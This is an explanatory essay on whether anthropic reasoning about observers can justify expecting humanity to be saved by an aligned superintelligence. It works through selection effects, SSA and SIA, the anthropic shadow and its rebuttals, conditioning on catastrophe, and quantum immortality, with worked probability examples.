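# Conditioning on survival: whether only futures with an aligned superintelligence can be the ones we observe

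## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Conditioning on survival means estimating probabilities, or the value of plans, on the assumption that humanity survives. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to the fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, will one day kill everyone. They argue roughly that a history ending in disaster leaves few or no people to observe it afterwards, so anyone who observes a history should expect it to be one in which humanity survives. They conclude that if humanity survives only when protected by an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose actions serve human interests as humans would endorse them, then people today should expect one in their future or suspect that one already protects them.

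Such a belief would affect decisions as well as forecasts. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and longtermists compare plans by their likely effects over very long periods. Someone who felt entitled to ignore every future that ends early would rank those plans quite differently.

### The argument in five steps

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

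1. Once superintelligence becomes possible, humanity dies out unless an aligned superintelligence protects it.
2. A history in which humanity dies out holds no human observers after that point, while a history that an aligned superintelligence saves may hold enormous numbers of them.
3. People should reason as if they were typical observers, a random pick from all the observers there are.
4. So people alive now should expect their own history to be one that an aligned superintelligence saves.
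5. So plans for the long-term future should give the other futures little or no weight.

Step 1 is a strong empirical claim. "Survival" here means only that human observers still exist after superintelligence becomes possible, and that definition does not require alignment. People might survive because nobody builds a superintelligence, or because a misaligned one has some reason to leave them alone. Even some sympathetic writers do not accept the step as it stands. Karlin, in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, expects that a war or a pandemic may keep humanity alive by delaying the technology.

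Step 2 is close to true by definition if only humans count as observers. It is less certain if a misaligned superintelligence is itself an observer or creates others. Step 3 is a rule of reasoning that philosophers dispute. Step 5 draws a conclusion about what to do from a claim about what to expect, which requires a decision theory as well as a probability.

The argument is weakest in the move to step 4. People alive today live before the histories that end split from the histories that continue. A doomed history has its own early twenty-first century, with just as many people reading about AI and wondering how things will turn out as a saved history has at the same date. So people living now cannot infer which kind of history they are in from the lack of *later* observers in doomed histories, unless they make some further assumption. Writers make different assumptions here, so the same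 slogan covers several arguments.

### Probability, value and an example

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. A card drawn from a full pack has a one-quarter probability of being a heart, but given that it is red, the probability is one half. If the dealer has shown that the card is red, the probability that it is a heart is now one half. If someone merely says "suppose it is red", one half answers a hypothetical question, and the probability for the actual card is still one quarter. The phrase "conditioning on survival" covers both uses, with survival either a fact already learned or only a supposition.

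Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in fifty of winning £100 has an expected value of £2. Longtermists usually defend their view with expected value, arguing that the future could be so large that a small increase in the chance of reaching it outweighs a sure benefit now. Step 5 changes this calculation by lowering the probability of some futures or excluding them.

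An example with invented numbers will make the later calculations easier to follow. Suppose that alignment, the task of building a superintelligence that serves human interests, is either easy or hard, and that nobody knows which. Each possibility has a prior probability of 0.5, a prior being the probability before the evidence under discussion comes in. If alignment is easy, an aligned superintelligence follows with probability 0.9. If it is hard, one follows with probability 0.1. Grant step 1, so that humanity survives exactly when the aligned superintelligence arrives. The probability of survival is then

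0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

The example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Whether alignment is easy is already settled, though we don't know the answer, while whether the builders succeed is still open. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin build a thought experiment on much the same contrast, using a guess at a digit of π and coins that nobody has flipped yet.

### Observers as a sample

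The argument's more respected source is the study of biased samples. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), which gave the subject much of its vocabulary, opens with the example of someone who nets a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If smaller fish slip through the net, the catch is no evidence about whether the pond holds any.

An observation selection effect is a similar bias, which arises because observations require someone to exist to make them. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily on similar planets, because intelligent beings will always find that their own planet produced intelligent life, however rare such planets are. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary telepathic survey of every alien in the cosmos. Each alien answers that intelligent life evolved on its planet, but the answers give no reason to think that life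 arises easily if the surveyor does not know how many aliens replied or how many planets there are. He adds that the existence of humans does count against a hypothesis that makes intelligent life unlikely to appear anywhere in the cosmos, because such a hypothesis predicts that there would be no observations.

In 1974 the cosmologist Brandon Carter stated the general idea as the principle that what people can expect to observe depends in part on the conditions their presence requires. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, read it as a warning about selection effects. In their view, such reasoning can remove the surprise from an observation but does not replace an ordinary causal explanation. Sandberg writes in *Observer selection effects* that the existence of observers does not "magically change the past or the laws of physics". The theory of selection effects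 does not imply that anything pushes history towards survival. This matters for the survival argument because it is easy to draw that conclusion from the fact that survivors will see a history in which they survived.

A warning about biased data is also weaker than step 3, which needs a rule that yields numbers. Under one of the two well-known candidates, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the actual observers in their reference class. By this rule, a driver on a two-lane road who knows nothing else should expect to be in the more crowded lane, since most drivers are.

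The strong self-sampling assumption is a variant that counts observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. Sandberg's example of supermarket queues shows why the unit of counting can matter. On each visit, a shopper picks at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. She joins each queue equally often but spends two thirds of her total waiting time in the slow one. If she is asked at a random moment of waiting which queue she is in, she should therefore bet on the slow one.

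This reasoning may not be specific to observers. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that the same sampling intuition holds for ordinary objects. A green ball, for example, more probably came from the larger group of green balls, even though no observer is involved.

The reference class is the group that people treat themselves as drawn from. A four-hour marathon is quick among beginners but slow among club runners, and a person's position among "all observers" similarly depends on who is counted. For the survival argument, the class could include only humans, all conscious beings, or people in computer simulations as well. Each choice can give a different answer, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. Azhar and Linnemann add that we cannot even define an observer precisely using current physical theories.

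Under the rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all *possible* observers, so worlds with more observers become more probable. The paper *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* compares this to fishing, where a person is more likely to catch a fish if the lake is full of them. SIA and SSA give different answers in an example from LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption*, in which a coin toss creates one observer if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Somebody who knows only that they are one of these observers should, under SIA, give tails a probability of two thirds, because two of the three possible observers live in the tails world. Under SSA, if nobody else exists, the probability stays at one half, because there is an observer to sample whichever way the coin lands.

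### Five versions of the claim

These tools can separate the arguments that the slogan conflates. Those arguments use different steps, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

The most modest version of the argument covers only humanity's survival so far. Humanity has survived every danger it has met, and if it had not, nobody would be here to record that. This version uses only step 2, applied to past catastrophes instead of future ones, and needs no premise about AI. Its central idea is the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes that people could not have found in their record because those catastrophes would have prevented them from existing.

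Conditioning on future survival is bolder. A person assumes they will survive and asks what must be true of the world for that to happen. This argument uses steps 1 and 2 but often replaces step 3 with an assumption about personal identity, namely that someone can count on finding themselves wherever a continuation of them exists. The usual support for this assumption is quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains its basis in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch of reality. If so, there may always be a branch on which the observer lives.

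The argument does not depend on quantum mechanics. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, treats quantum immortality as a special case of "multiverse immortality", which assumes only a big world, meaning one large enough to contain many copies of any observer with different futures, and a view of identity on which a person can survive as a copy. Miller and Turchin add the "future anthropic shadow", their term for the claim that present events may already show signs of future survival.

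The version that counts observers depends almost entirely on steps 2 and 3, with step 1 only identifying which histories contain many observers. Karlin relies on strong SSA and assumes that "observer-rich futures outweigh dead-end timelines". But sampling rules do not obviously favour this result. The best-known application of SSA, the doomsday argument, supports the opposite conclusion: if humanity had a vast future ahead, people alive now would be improbably early among all humans, so the future is probably short.

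Ancestor simulations could close the gap before step 4 more directly, because the extra observers would seem to live in the present. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of an earlier period whose inhabitants have experiences like those of the original people. If civilisations that survive run many such simulations, most people who seem to live in the early twenty-first century could be inside one, and the existence of these simulated people would show that some civilisation had already survived. This version keeps step 3 but replaces step 2 with the assumptions that simulated people are conscious, which Karlin admits is uncertain, and that misaligned superintelligences do not run comparable numbers of simulations.

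Outside protection differs from the rest because it proposes an actual cause of survival. In this account, a superintelligence from elsewhere, or one acting on behalf of another civilisation, prevents this history from ending. Step 1 then holds only if the aligned superintelligence can be one that humans didn't make. Step 3 is no longer needed, because the protection doesn't depend on how observers are counted.

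A related proposal is that a misaligned AI might spare humanity because it suspects that it is in a simulation, or because of acausal trade, an exchange in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If it works, step 1 is false, because people would survive under a misaligned AI.

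### Where the idea circulates

Little has been written directly about this argument, and most of it is on forums, above all LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. The usual label there is "anthropic immortality", which sometimes means quantum immortality and sometimes the looser idea that humanity will survive for reasons to do with observers. One of the more explicit treatments is a satirical post, *AI Safety via Luck*. Its section on "anthropic immortality alignment" describes a civilisation that commits itself to whatever plan a quantum random number generator suggests, so that the luckier branches will have carried out a good one.

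Karlin's 2025 LessWrong essay and a forum post by Miller and Turchin stand out as serious statements of the idea. Karlin assumes, for the sake of the hypothesis, that anthropic shadow can validly be extended into the future, but warns that the theory "could just be false". Miller and Turchin's post later became a journal article with a narrower claim. In it, Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what someone who believes in both quantum immortality and a high risk from AI should take to be the likely cause of their own survival. They conclude that holding both beliefs forces that person to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning, the ordinary updating of probabilities on evidence.

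There is much more academic work on the separate parts, including books and papers on selection effects, SSA and SIA, and the doomsday argument. No peer-reviewed paper seems to defend the whole chain down to step 5. The forum posts are therefore the primary sources, and they contain many concessions. For example, Miller and Turchin write that "we haven't proved it yet" about the future anthropic shadow, the part that would let people infer their survival from current news.

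## What our survival so far tells us about risk

The most modest version of the argument relies only on humanity's survival so far. That survival may be less reassuring than it looks, because if the anthropic shadow keeps us from observing the deadliest catastrophes, natural disasters could be far more common than the geological record suggests.

Critics have argued that this reasoning fails in most settings, and I think they are right, although the mistake is not easy to spot.

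### The formula

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) models the effect with one kind of catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that may have happened during one period of the past. The catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q, and if it doesn't, humanity survives for certain. Ćirković had already used the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

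People can then be here in two ways. Either nothing happened, which has probability 1 − P, or the catastrophe happened and humanity came through it, which has probability PQ. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Dividing the original P by this figure gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

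Their example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. The probability that survivors have the catastrophe in their past is then 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.091, and η is 5.5. Out of a thousand Earths with these odds, 500 would escape the eruption, and people would survive it on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 Earths that still had people, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their record, although the true chance was one in two.

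Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times the initial estimate. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so for events that would certainly kill everyone they recommend "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares when those estimates rest mainly on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can judge the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood, and that knowledge doesn't depend on Earth having escaped such a collision.

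Ćirković and colleagues also criticised a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle colliders are safe. Hut and Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any collider could reach, without disaster. Ćirković and colleagues replied that if such a collision had destroyed the whole region, nobody would be around to report it.

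### Why the record is still a fair guide

The formula correctly gives what survivors will find in their past when P is known, but someone estimating a risk has to infer P from that record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, works through that second problem with a character called Jack, who belongs to the nth generation of people on Earth. An eruption comes before each generation with probability P, and each eruption spares humanity with probability Q. Jack knows Q, and he finds k eruptions in the geological record, none of them fatal. For any given P, the probability of that whole record, including the fact that humanity survived it, is

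n! / (k!(n − k)!) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor, Q^k, is the chance of surviving k eruptions. It doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect which values of P fit the record best. The remaining factors are the ordinary formula for a biased coin, which is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency. With a long enough record, Jack should be confident that the true rate is close to the rate he sees.

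Thomas compares this to a man who repeatedly tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays silent. Before the man counts the heads, the silence is evidence that there were few of them. Once he has the count, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

The factor of 5.5 disappears once Jack's survival is counted as evidence. Suppose that Q is 0.1, and that Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. If he takes his survival for granted, this record favours P = 1/2 over P = 1/11 by a factor of about 3.9, because survivors of a dangerous world tend to have unusually quiet pasts. But surviving eleven generations was itself about 280 times more likely at the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours that rate by a factor of about 72. The shadow argument leaves out the second factor. Thomas regards this as a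 form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is.

The comparison with survivorship bias fails for the same reason. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from none of them having died of a heart attack, because she selected only people who had lived that long. If she had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, the diet would look rather good. Similarly, if the maker of Bostrom's fishing net designed it to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. In both cases, what we can infer depends on how the sample came about as well as on what it could have contained.

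A defender might reply that Jack is special because he could not have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who lives safely on Mars and learns everything Jack knows about Earth. Jill could have discovered that Earth was dead, so her evidence is not subject to an anthropic shadow, and she should clearly treat the record as a guide to the risk. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Their shared knowledge leaves exactly those two possibilities open whatever the value of P, so learning which one is true provides no evidence about volcanoes.

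Thomas assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. He expects others to dispute this premise, and the doomsday argument depends on rejecting it.

### The sampling rules agree

Even so, SSA doesn't support the anthropic shadow argument when there is only one world. Suppose a cold war was equally likely to carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. What should someone living afterwards believe about the risk?

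We exclude the histories that ended. The surviving high-risk history has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the surviving low-risk history has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Half of the people in each surviving history live after the war, so that factor cancels under SSA. The odds are 90 to 1 that the risk was low, and the probability that it was high falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

SIA gives the same odds of 90 to 1. It gives less weight from the start to histories that end early, so the high risk starts with a probability of about 35%, and survival changes that probability less than it does under SSA. The two rules agree because every history that hasn't been ruled out contains two billion people. If survivors of the dangerous world also faced worse dangers later, and so had fewer descendants, SSA would shift some probability back towards the high risk. That shift would come from the doomsday argument,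 not from gaps in the historical record.

A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild and have descendants. If such wars were common, many people would live after one and know about it, so the absence of one in our past is still evidence against frequent nuclear war.

### Betting on the gun that did not fire

If there is only one world, the defender can only reply that existence is never surprising, so nobody can learn anything from it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, tests this idea with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If the player can learn nothing from surviving, they still have no idea which gun they picked and should be indifferent between keeping it and switching for a second round.

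That indifference would be disastrous. A player who plans to keep the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, almost always by having picked the safe gun at the start. A player who plans to switch must face the dangerous gun once, and so survives both rounds about one time in 1,000. The post gives a similar example with two planets, one of which is known to suffer catastrophes much more often than the other. People who evolved on a planet with a quiet past would be unwise to discount that past and move to the other planet.

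A related objection is that following the shadow argument makes a person reflectively inconsistent, meaning that they reason in a way they would want to change on reflection. Before the first round, anyone who wants to live would adopt the plan "if I survive, keep this gun". Someone who follows the shadow argument drops this plan after surviving, even though the plan was made for that case.

One can extend the objection by supposing that a fatal shot turns the player into a ghost who can see everything but change nothing. The living player's best plan therefore stays the same. But the ghost could observe the fatal shot, which removes the supposed reason for ignoring survival. If the shadow argument implies different plans for the two games, its conclusion depends on something that makes no difference to success. The comparison assumes that the ghost's experiences count for nothing, because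 a player who cared about the ghost's possible suffering would face different stakes.

Even so, a clean record does not always indicate safety. Suppose a disaster happens only when two coins both land heads, and each coin is either fair or unable to land heads. If each has landed heads at some point, but never both together, then both are fair and the next joint toss has a one-in-four chance of disaster. Near misses can therefore reveal a serious risk of a disaster that has never happened. The calculation would be the same if two heads won a diamond, so the lesson is about using all the evidence and has no special connection with death.

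A commenter on the post put the opposing view in statistical terms, arguing that because people see only the histories that contain them, they should use the probability of their record *given* survival. The same step produced the factor of 3.9 in Jack's case, and it discards the evidence that survival provides. The commenter later withdrew the argument.

### One Earth or many

A comment under *Against Anthropic Shadow* restricts the roulette conclusion to "the one world case". If there is only one Earth, the existence of any survivors is evidence against high risk, because a dangerous world would probably have none. But if there are billions of Earths, some will survive at almost any level of risk, so we learn very little from the existence of survivors.

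*Nuclear Fine-Tuning: How Many Worlds Have Been Destroyed?* builds a defence on this point by borrowing from the debate over why the laws of physics seem suited to life. If many universes exist, life in one of them is weaker evidence for a designer. Similarly, the post argues, if many versions of Earth exist, reaching the present without a nuclear catastrophe is weaker evidence that nuclear peace is stable.

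The cold-war example can test the idea. Suppose that there is a vast number of Earths and that all of them share the same risk, either 99% or 10%. The odds that the risk was low, for someone living after the war, depend on the rule they use:

| Sampling rule | One Earth | Many Earths |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 90 to 1 | about 48 to 1 |
| SSA, with only people living after the war | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
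| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The 48 to 1 ratio comes from comparing shares of the population. About 1% of people live after the war in the high-risk universe, and about 47% do in the low-risk universe, so living after the war is still strong evidence of low risk. The evidence disappears only if the reference class leaves out everyone who lived before the war, because then all its members are survivors in both universes.

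Even this narrow reference class does not produce an anthropic shadow if the risk varies from one Earth to another. In a universe where half the Earths are dangerous and half are fairly safe, survivors on the safer Earths outnumber those on the dangerous ones by 90 to 1, so a survivor should expect to be on a safer Earth. The shadow therefore requires many worlds, a risk they all share and a reference class restricted to people at the same stage of history.

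That last requirement is hard to justify. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that it is unclear what the "same" stage would mean once the class includes aliens. It could be 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there or 100,000 years after its inhabitants acquired language, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. The post also cites Bostrom's own standard that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they hold up under reasonable changes of reference class. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument by that standard, and the post says we should reject the anthropic shadow for the same reason.

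Even if the anthropic shadow is real, its effect may be limited. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by one or two orders of magnitude in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. The paper puts more emphasis on "anthropic fragility", the possibility that a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, like the bursting of an overfilled balloon, and that a small human action such as further warming could set it off. Inferring present fragility from past luck relies on the narrow reference class and so has the same problems, but a new human action could upset an old balance whether or not the shadow is real.

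### What the risk estimates have done about it

Some researchers have tried to measure natural risk in ways that avoid the anthropic shadow. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) asked how often a cosmic event sterilises a typical region of space. They thought that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years did not rule out even an average of one such event every 10,000 years, because observers will always find themselves in a region that has escaped.

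Researchers can estimate the risk of most catastrophes by looking at other objects. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see very old stars that are still intact. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of space, is harder to check because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

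Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often sterilising events such as vacuum decay occur. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form late planets, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. They weighted an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by the chance that a region had survived until then. This gave the probability that an observer's planet formed as late as ours. They concluded that the average time between sterilising events exceeds 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence.

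Thomas objects that this method still treats the evolution of observers as background and so ignores what it tells us about the rate. If the calculation includes all the evidence in the model, the fact that space here has lasted about 13.7 billion years is enough to set the limit, and the comparable limit rises from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion. On this view, the correction for the shadow made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

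Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, studied natural threats to humans. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and asked which rates fit badly with the age of our species. A yearly risk of one in 14,000 would make surviving 200,000 years about a million times less likely than a negligible risk would. Rejecting rates that make survival at least ten times less likely gives an upper bound of one in 87,000. If the record is extended to the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, this bound falls to one in 870,000. These bounds are based on how likely our survival would be at different rates. Calculating the probability that the rate is low would also require a prior.

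Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for the anthropic shadow by supposing that humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. They tried four models of when this step happens. If it happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by at most about a factor of two, however long the step usually takes. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few lineages to reach science would have done so unusually quickly. If humans typically died out within a thousand years, a typical group of surviving scientists would find about a thousand years of history behind them, whereas we find hundreds of thousands.

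The check fails if science requires a fixed wait of nearly 200,000 years. Every observer would then find at least that much history, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed wait implausible because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change. Thomas argues that survival is evidence of low risk even in this case, because Jill, watching from Mars, would count humanity's 200,000 years as such evidence, and people on Earth know the same facts.

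A review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, still reports the bound of one in 870,000 a year. It also repeats Baum's caution that the figure leaves out how old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. An eruption that hunters living in scattered bands could survive might do more harm to a society that depends on global trade, but that doesn't mean it could kill everyone.

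### What past survival says about AI

Rejecting the anthropic shadow makes our past survival more reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but not much more reassuring about AI. Two hundred thousand years without a fatal impact are informative because the danger was present throughout. Humans have not yet built a superintelligence, so we have not yet faced that danger, let alone survived it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bounds don't cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, and Tegmark and Bostrom say the same of theirs.

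The earlier example, in which alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, shows why. If people were just as likely to survive to the present in either case, their survival leaves the probabilities at 50% each. Suppose instead that some weaker system had a 1% chance of killing everyone by now if alignment is hard, and no chance if it is easy. Survival would then raise the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to about 50.3%.

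Because there is no track record, estimates of the risk from AI rest largely on theory and expert judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% probability to AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. The survey shows how worried many researchers are, but it can't substitute for a track record.

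Some people nevertheless argue that if superintelligence usually ends in disaster, humanity's survival so far is more likely to have some lasting cause than to be repeated luck. That cause might be a long effort on alignment while AI stood still, but AI has plainly kept advancing. Another possibility is that the easiest route to general intelligence leads first to systems with few goals of their own, which would give developers both the time and the idea to make the first superintelligence similar. A more exotic possibility is that a hidden protector could be keeping humanity safe.

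The strength of this argument depends on d, the probability that AI with stronger goals of its own would have killed everyone by now. Survival multiplies the odds in favour of the milder route by 1/(1 − d), so the odds grow tenfold if d is 0.9 but only by about 2% if d is 0.02. Critics think d is close to zero because the AI systems built so far have lacked the power to kill everyone, whatever their goals. They think the dangerous change still lies ahead.

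Supporters of the argument can answer that superintelligence might need far less computing power than today's largest models use, in which case somebody could have stumbled on it years ago. People can investigate that claim about computer science without any theory of observers. They can also directly examine what goals existing AI systems pursue, and their findings will largely replace any inference from the fact that everyone is still alive.

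## Survival that has not happened yet

Humanity has no track record against superintelligence, so some people suppose that humanity will survive and ask what the world must be like for that to happen.

In the easy-or-hard example, where humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard, this supposition makes a large difference. Easy alignment contributes 0.45 of the total survival probability of 0.5, so

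P(easy, given survival) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

But all that people have observed is that they are alive *before* the outcome. They would be alive at this date whether alignment is easy or hard, so the observation has probability 1 either way:

P(easy, given alive before the outcome) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Both calculations are correct, but it is a mistake to apply 0.9, which is right for a world known to survive, to a world whose survival is still uncertain.

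### Supposing and observing

Survivors should believe afterwards that alignment was easy with probability 0.9. There is a matching figure for the other outcome. If humanity dies, the probability that alignment was easy is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. People today don't know which outcome is coming, so they have to weight each figure by the chance of the outcome it belongs to:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

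The same balance holds for any evidence a person expects to receive. If good news would raise a probability, bad news must lower it, and today's probability is the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each kind of news is. Someone who moves to 0.9 today is treating the good news as if it had already arrived and ignoring the chance of bad news.

A defender may object that nobody will ever hold the belief that the 0.1 describes, because everyone will be dead. But Jill, the observer on Mars in Thomas's example, would hold it if she watched the disaster through a telescope, and whether she has a telescope doesn't affect how hard alignment on Earth is.

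Two bets show where each number applies. Suppose a mathematician will announce next week whether alignment is easy. A ticket that pays £1 if it is should cost 50p. Now suppose the ticket pays out only after superintelligence has arrived, and the bookmaker refunds every stake if humanity dies. The fair price is then 90p, because the refund removes the futures in which humanity dies from the bet. Any long-term bet on AI works a little like this, since nobody would be left to bear the loss if humanity died. So 90p can be a sensible price even if nobody forecasts a 90% chance that alignment is easy.

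The supposition that humanity will survive would become evidence if someone reliable confirmed it. A comment on Miller and Turchin's thought experiment compares belief in quantum immortality to meeting a genie who says that you will live forever. If a trustworthy genie promised that humanity would survive, people should move to 0.9 at once, because the genie would be more likely to promise this in a world where alignment is easy. Without a genie, the argument needs some other reason to treat future survival as known.

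### Imagining the catastrophe away

"Assume we survive" can also mean something quite different from a conditional probability. Garrabrant draws the distinction in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, a forum post about questions such as "when will artificial general intelligence arrive, conditional on civilisation not collapsing first?" Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Garrabrant thinks most people who hear the question imagine that collapse is magically impossible, which is more useful but isn't what the words mean.

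In the post's example, Alice thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if nothing interferes. She thinks the same of a nuclear war that would cause extinction. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other. If war were impossible, her median date for AGI would be 50 years from now.

If Alice conditions on no war coming before AGI, she expects AGI much sooner, even though she has learned nothing about how fast AI is progressing. War comes first in a tenth of the futures in which AGI is due in year 10 and in nine tenths of those in which it is due in year 90, so discarding the futures in which war comes first removes most of the late dates and few of the early ones. Garrabrant gives the new median as 33 years, but that figure is the mean, and the median is about 29.

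The post also describes how to properly imagine that a catastrophe doesn't happen. Alice draws a possible future at random. If it contains a war in year 40, she keeps the first 40 years and redraws only what follows, repeating this until the future ends with AGI. Ordinary conditioning would discard the whole future and start again from today, which gives early AGI another chance to occur each time. One commenter points out that Garrabrant's procedure returns the original 50 years.

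Another commenter shows how strange the conditional answer can be. Someone expects humans to land on another planet in 50 years unless some misfortune delays them. The expected date rightly gets later as the imagined misfortune gets worse. But once the misfortune is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the expected date jumps back to an earlier one.

In the easy-or-hard example, imagining the catastrophe away leaves the probability of easy alignment at 0.5. If a magic shield would save everyone whether or not the alignment work succeeded, surviving would be no evidence of how hard that work was. So a person who says "assume we make it" could mean a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, and should say which. Real dangers also share causes, which limits this exercise. If political rivalry speeds up AI and makes war more likely, it isn't clear how much of that rivalry Alice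 should imagine away along with the war.

### Can anyone expect not to survive?

A defender of the survival argument has a better reply, which doesn't depend on confusing two questions. Nobody can observe their own absence, so each person will only ever find that they have survived so far. The defender can then ask why anyone should give weight to a future they could never find themselves in.

If there is only one world, this reply is weak. A patient who dies under anaesthetic never observes their death, but that doesn't make the operation safer. The defender needs a guarantee that some continuation of the patient always exists, which quantum immortality is supposed to provide.

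The usual thought experiment is Schrödinger's cat from the cat's point of view. A quantum event either kills the observer instantly or leaves them unharmed. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, both results occur, but only one branch still has an observer. The physicist Euan Squires concluded that such an observer should always expect to survive. Turchin, who takes the idea seriously, warns that it is never a reason for suicide, partly because the observer would probably be seriously injured in many of the branches where they survive.

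Big-world immortality relies instead on a distant copy of the observer escaping the danger. Turchin defines immortality as every observer-moment having at least one successor, a next moment in the same observer's experience. He admits that this definition tacitly assumes that the existence of a successor is enough for survival, which many people reject. He compares this to a library with infinitely many copies of every book, where losing one copy doesn't remove the book. A reader could agree about the book and still doubt that they survive if a distant copy of them does.

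The common objection is that deaths reduce an observer's *measure*, the share of reality that the observer occupies. After ten events that each kill with probability one half, the observer survives on only 1/1,024 of the branches. Turchin answers that some preferences don't depend on measure, and another defence, in the comments on Miller and Turchin's post, is that ordinary branching constantly divides a person's measure. But ordinary branching only splits the total among that person's successors, while deaths reduce it.

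The dispute among people who accept many worlds is therefore over what to expect. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls the two camps immortalists and mortalists. It gives the physicist Max Tegmark as an example of an immortalist, and the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace as mortalists. Carroll argues that the branches where a person dies are as real as the others and just as much part of that person's future. Papineau accuses immortalists of "premature renormalisation". After the event, a survivor can rescale the weights of the surviving branches to add up to 1. Immortalists do this before the event, which is the same move as adopting 0.9 today.

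*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that Papineau has assumed what he needs to prove. If every outcome happens, there is no objective chance of death, only branches with different weights, and the dispute is about how those weights should guide expectations. The paper separates "what will happen?" from "in which futures should I expect to find myself?" and treats the second question as conditional. Someone wondering what kind of home they could give a child considers only the futures in which they have a child, and an immortalist considers only the futures in which they have successors.

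This may make immortalism defensible as a view about personal experience, but it does very little to support the survival argument. The paper accepts that the Born rule, the standard quantum rule for probabilities, applies to every question about what will happen, including who survives. Whether humanity survives superintelligence is such a question, so an immortalist who cares about her children, or about people in the far future, should use the same probabilities as everyone else. Papineau similarly says that he can reasonably care what happens to his garden after his death.

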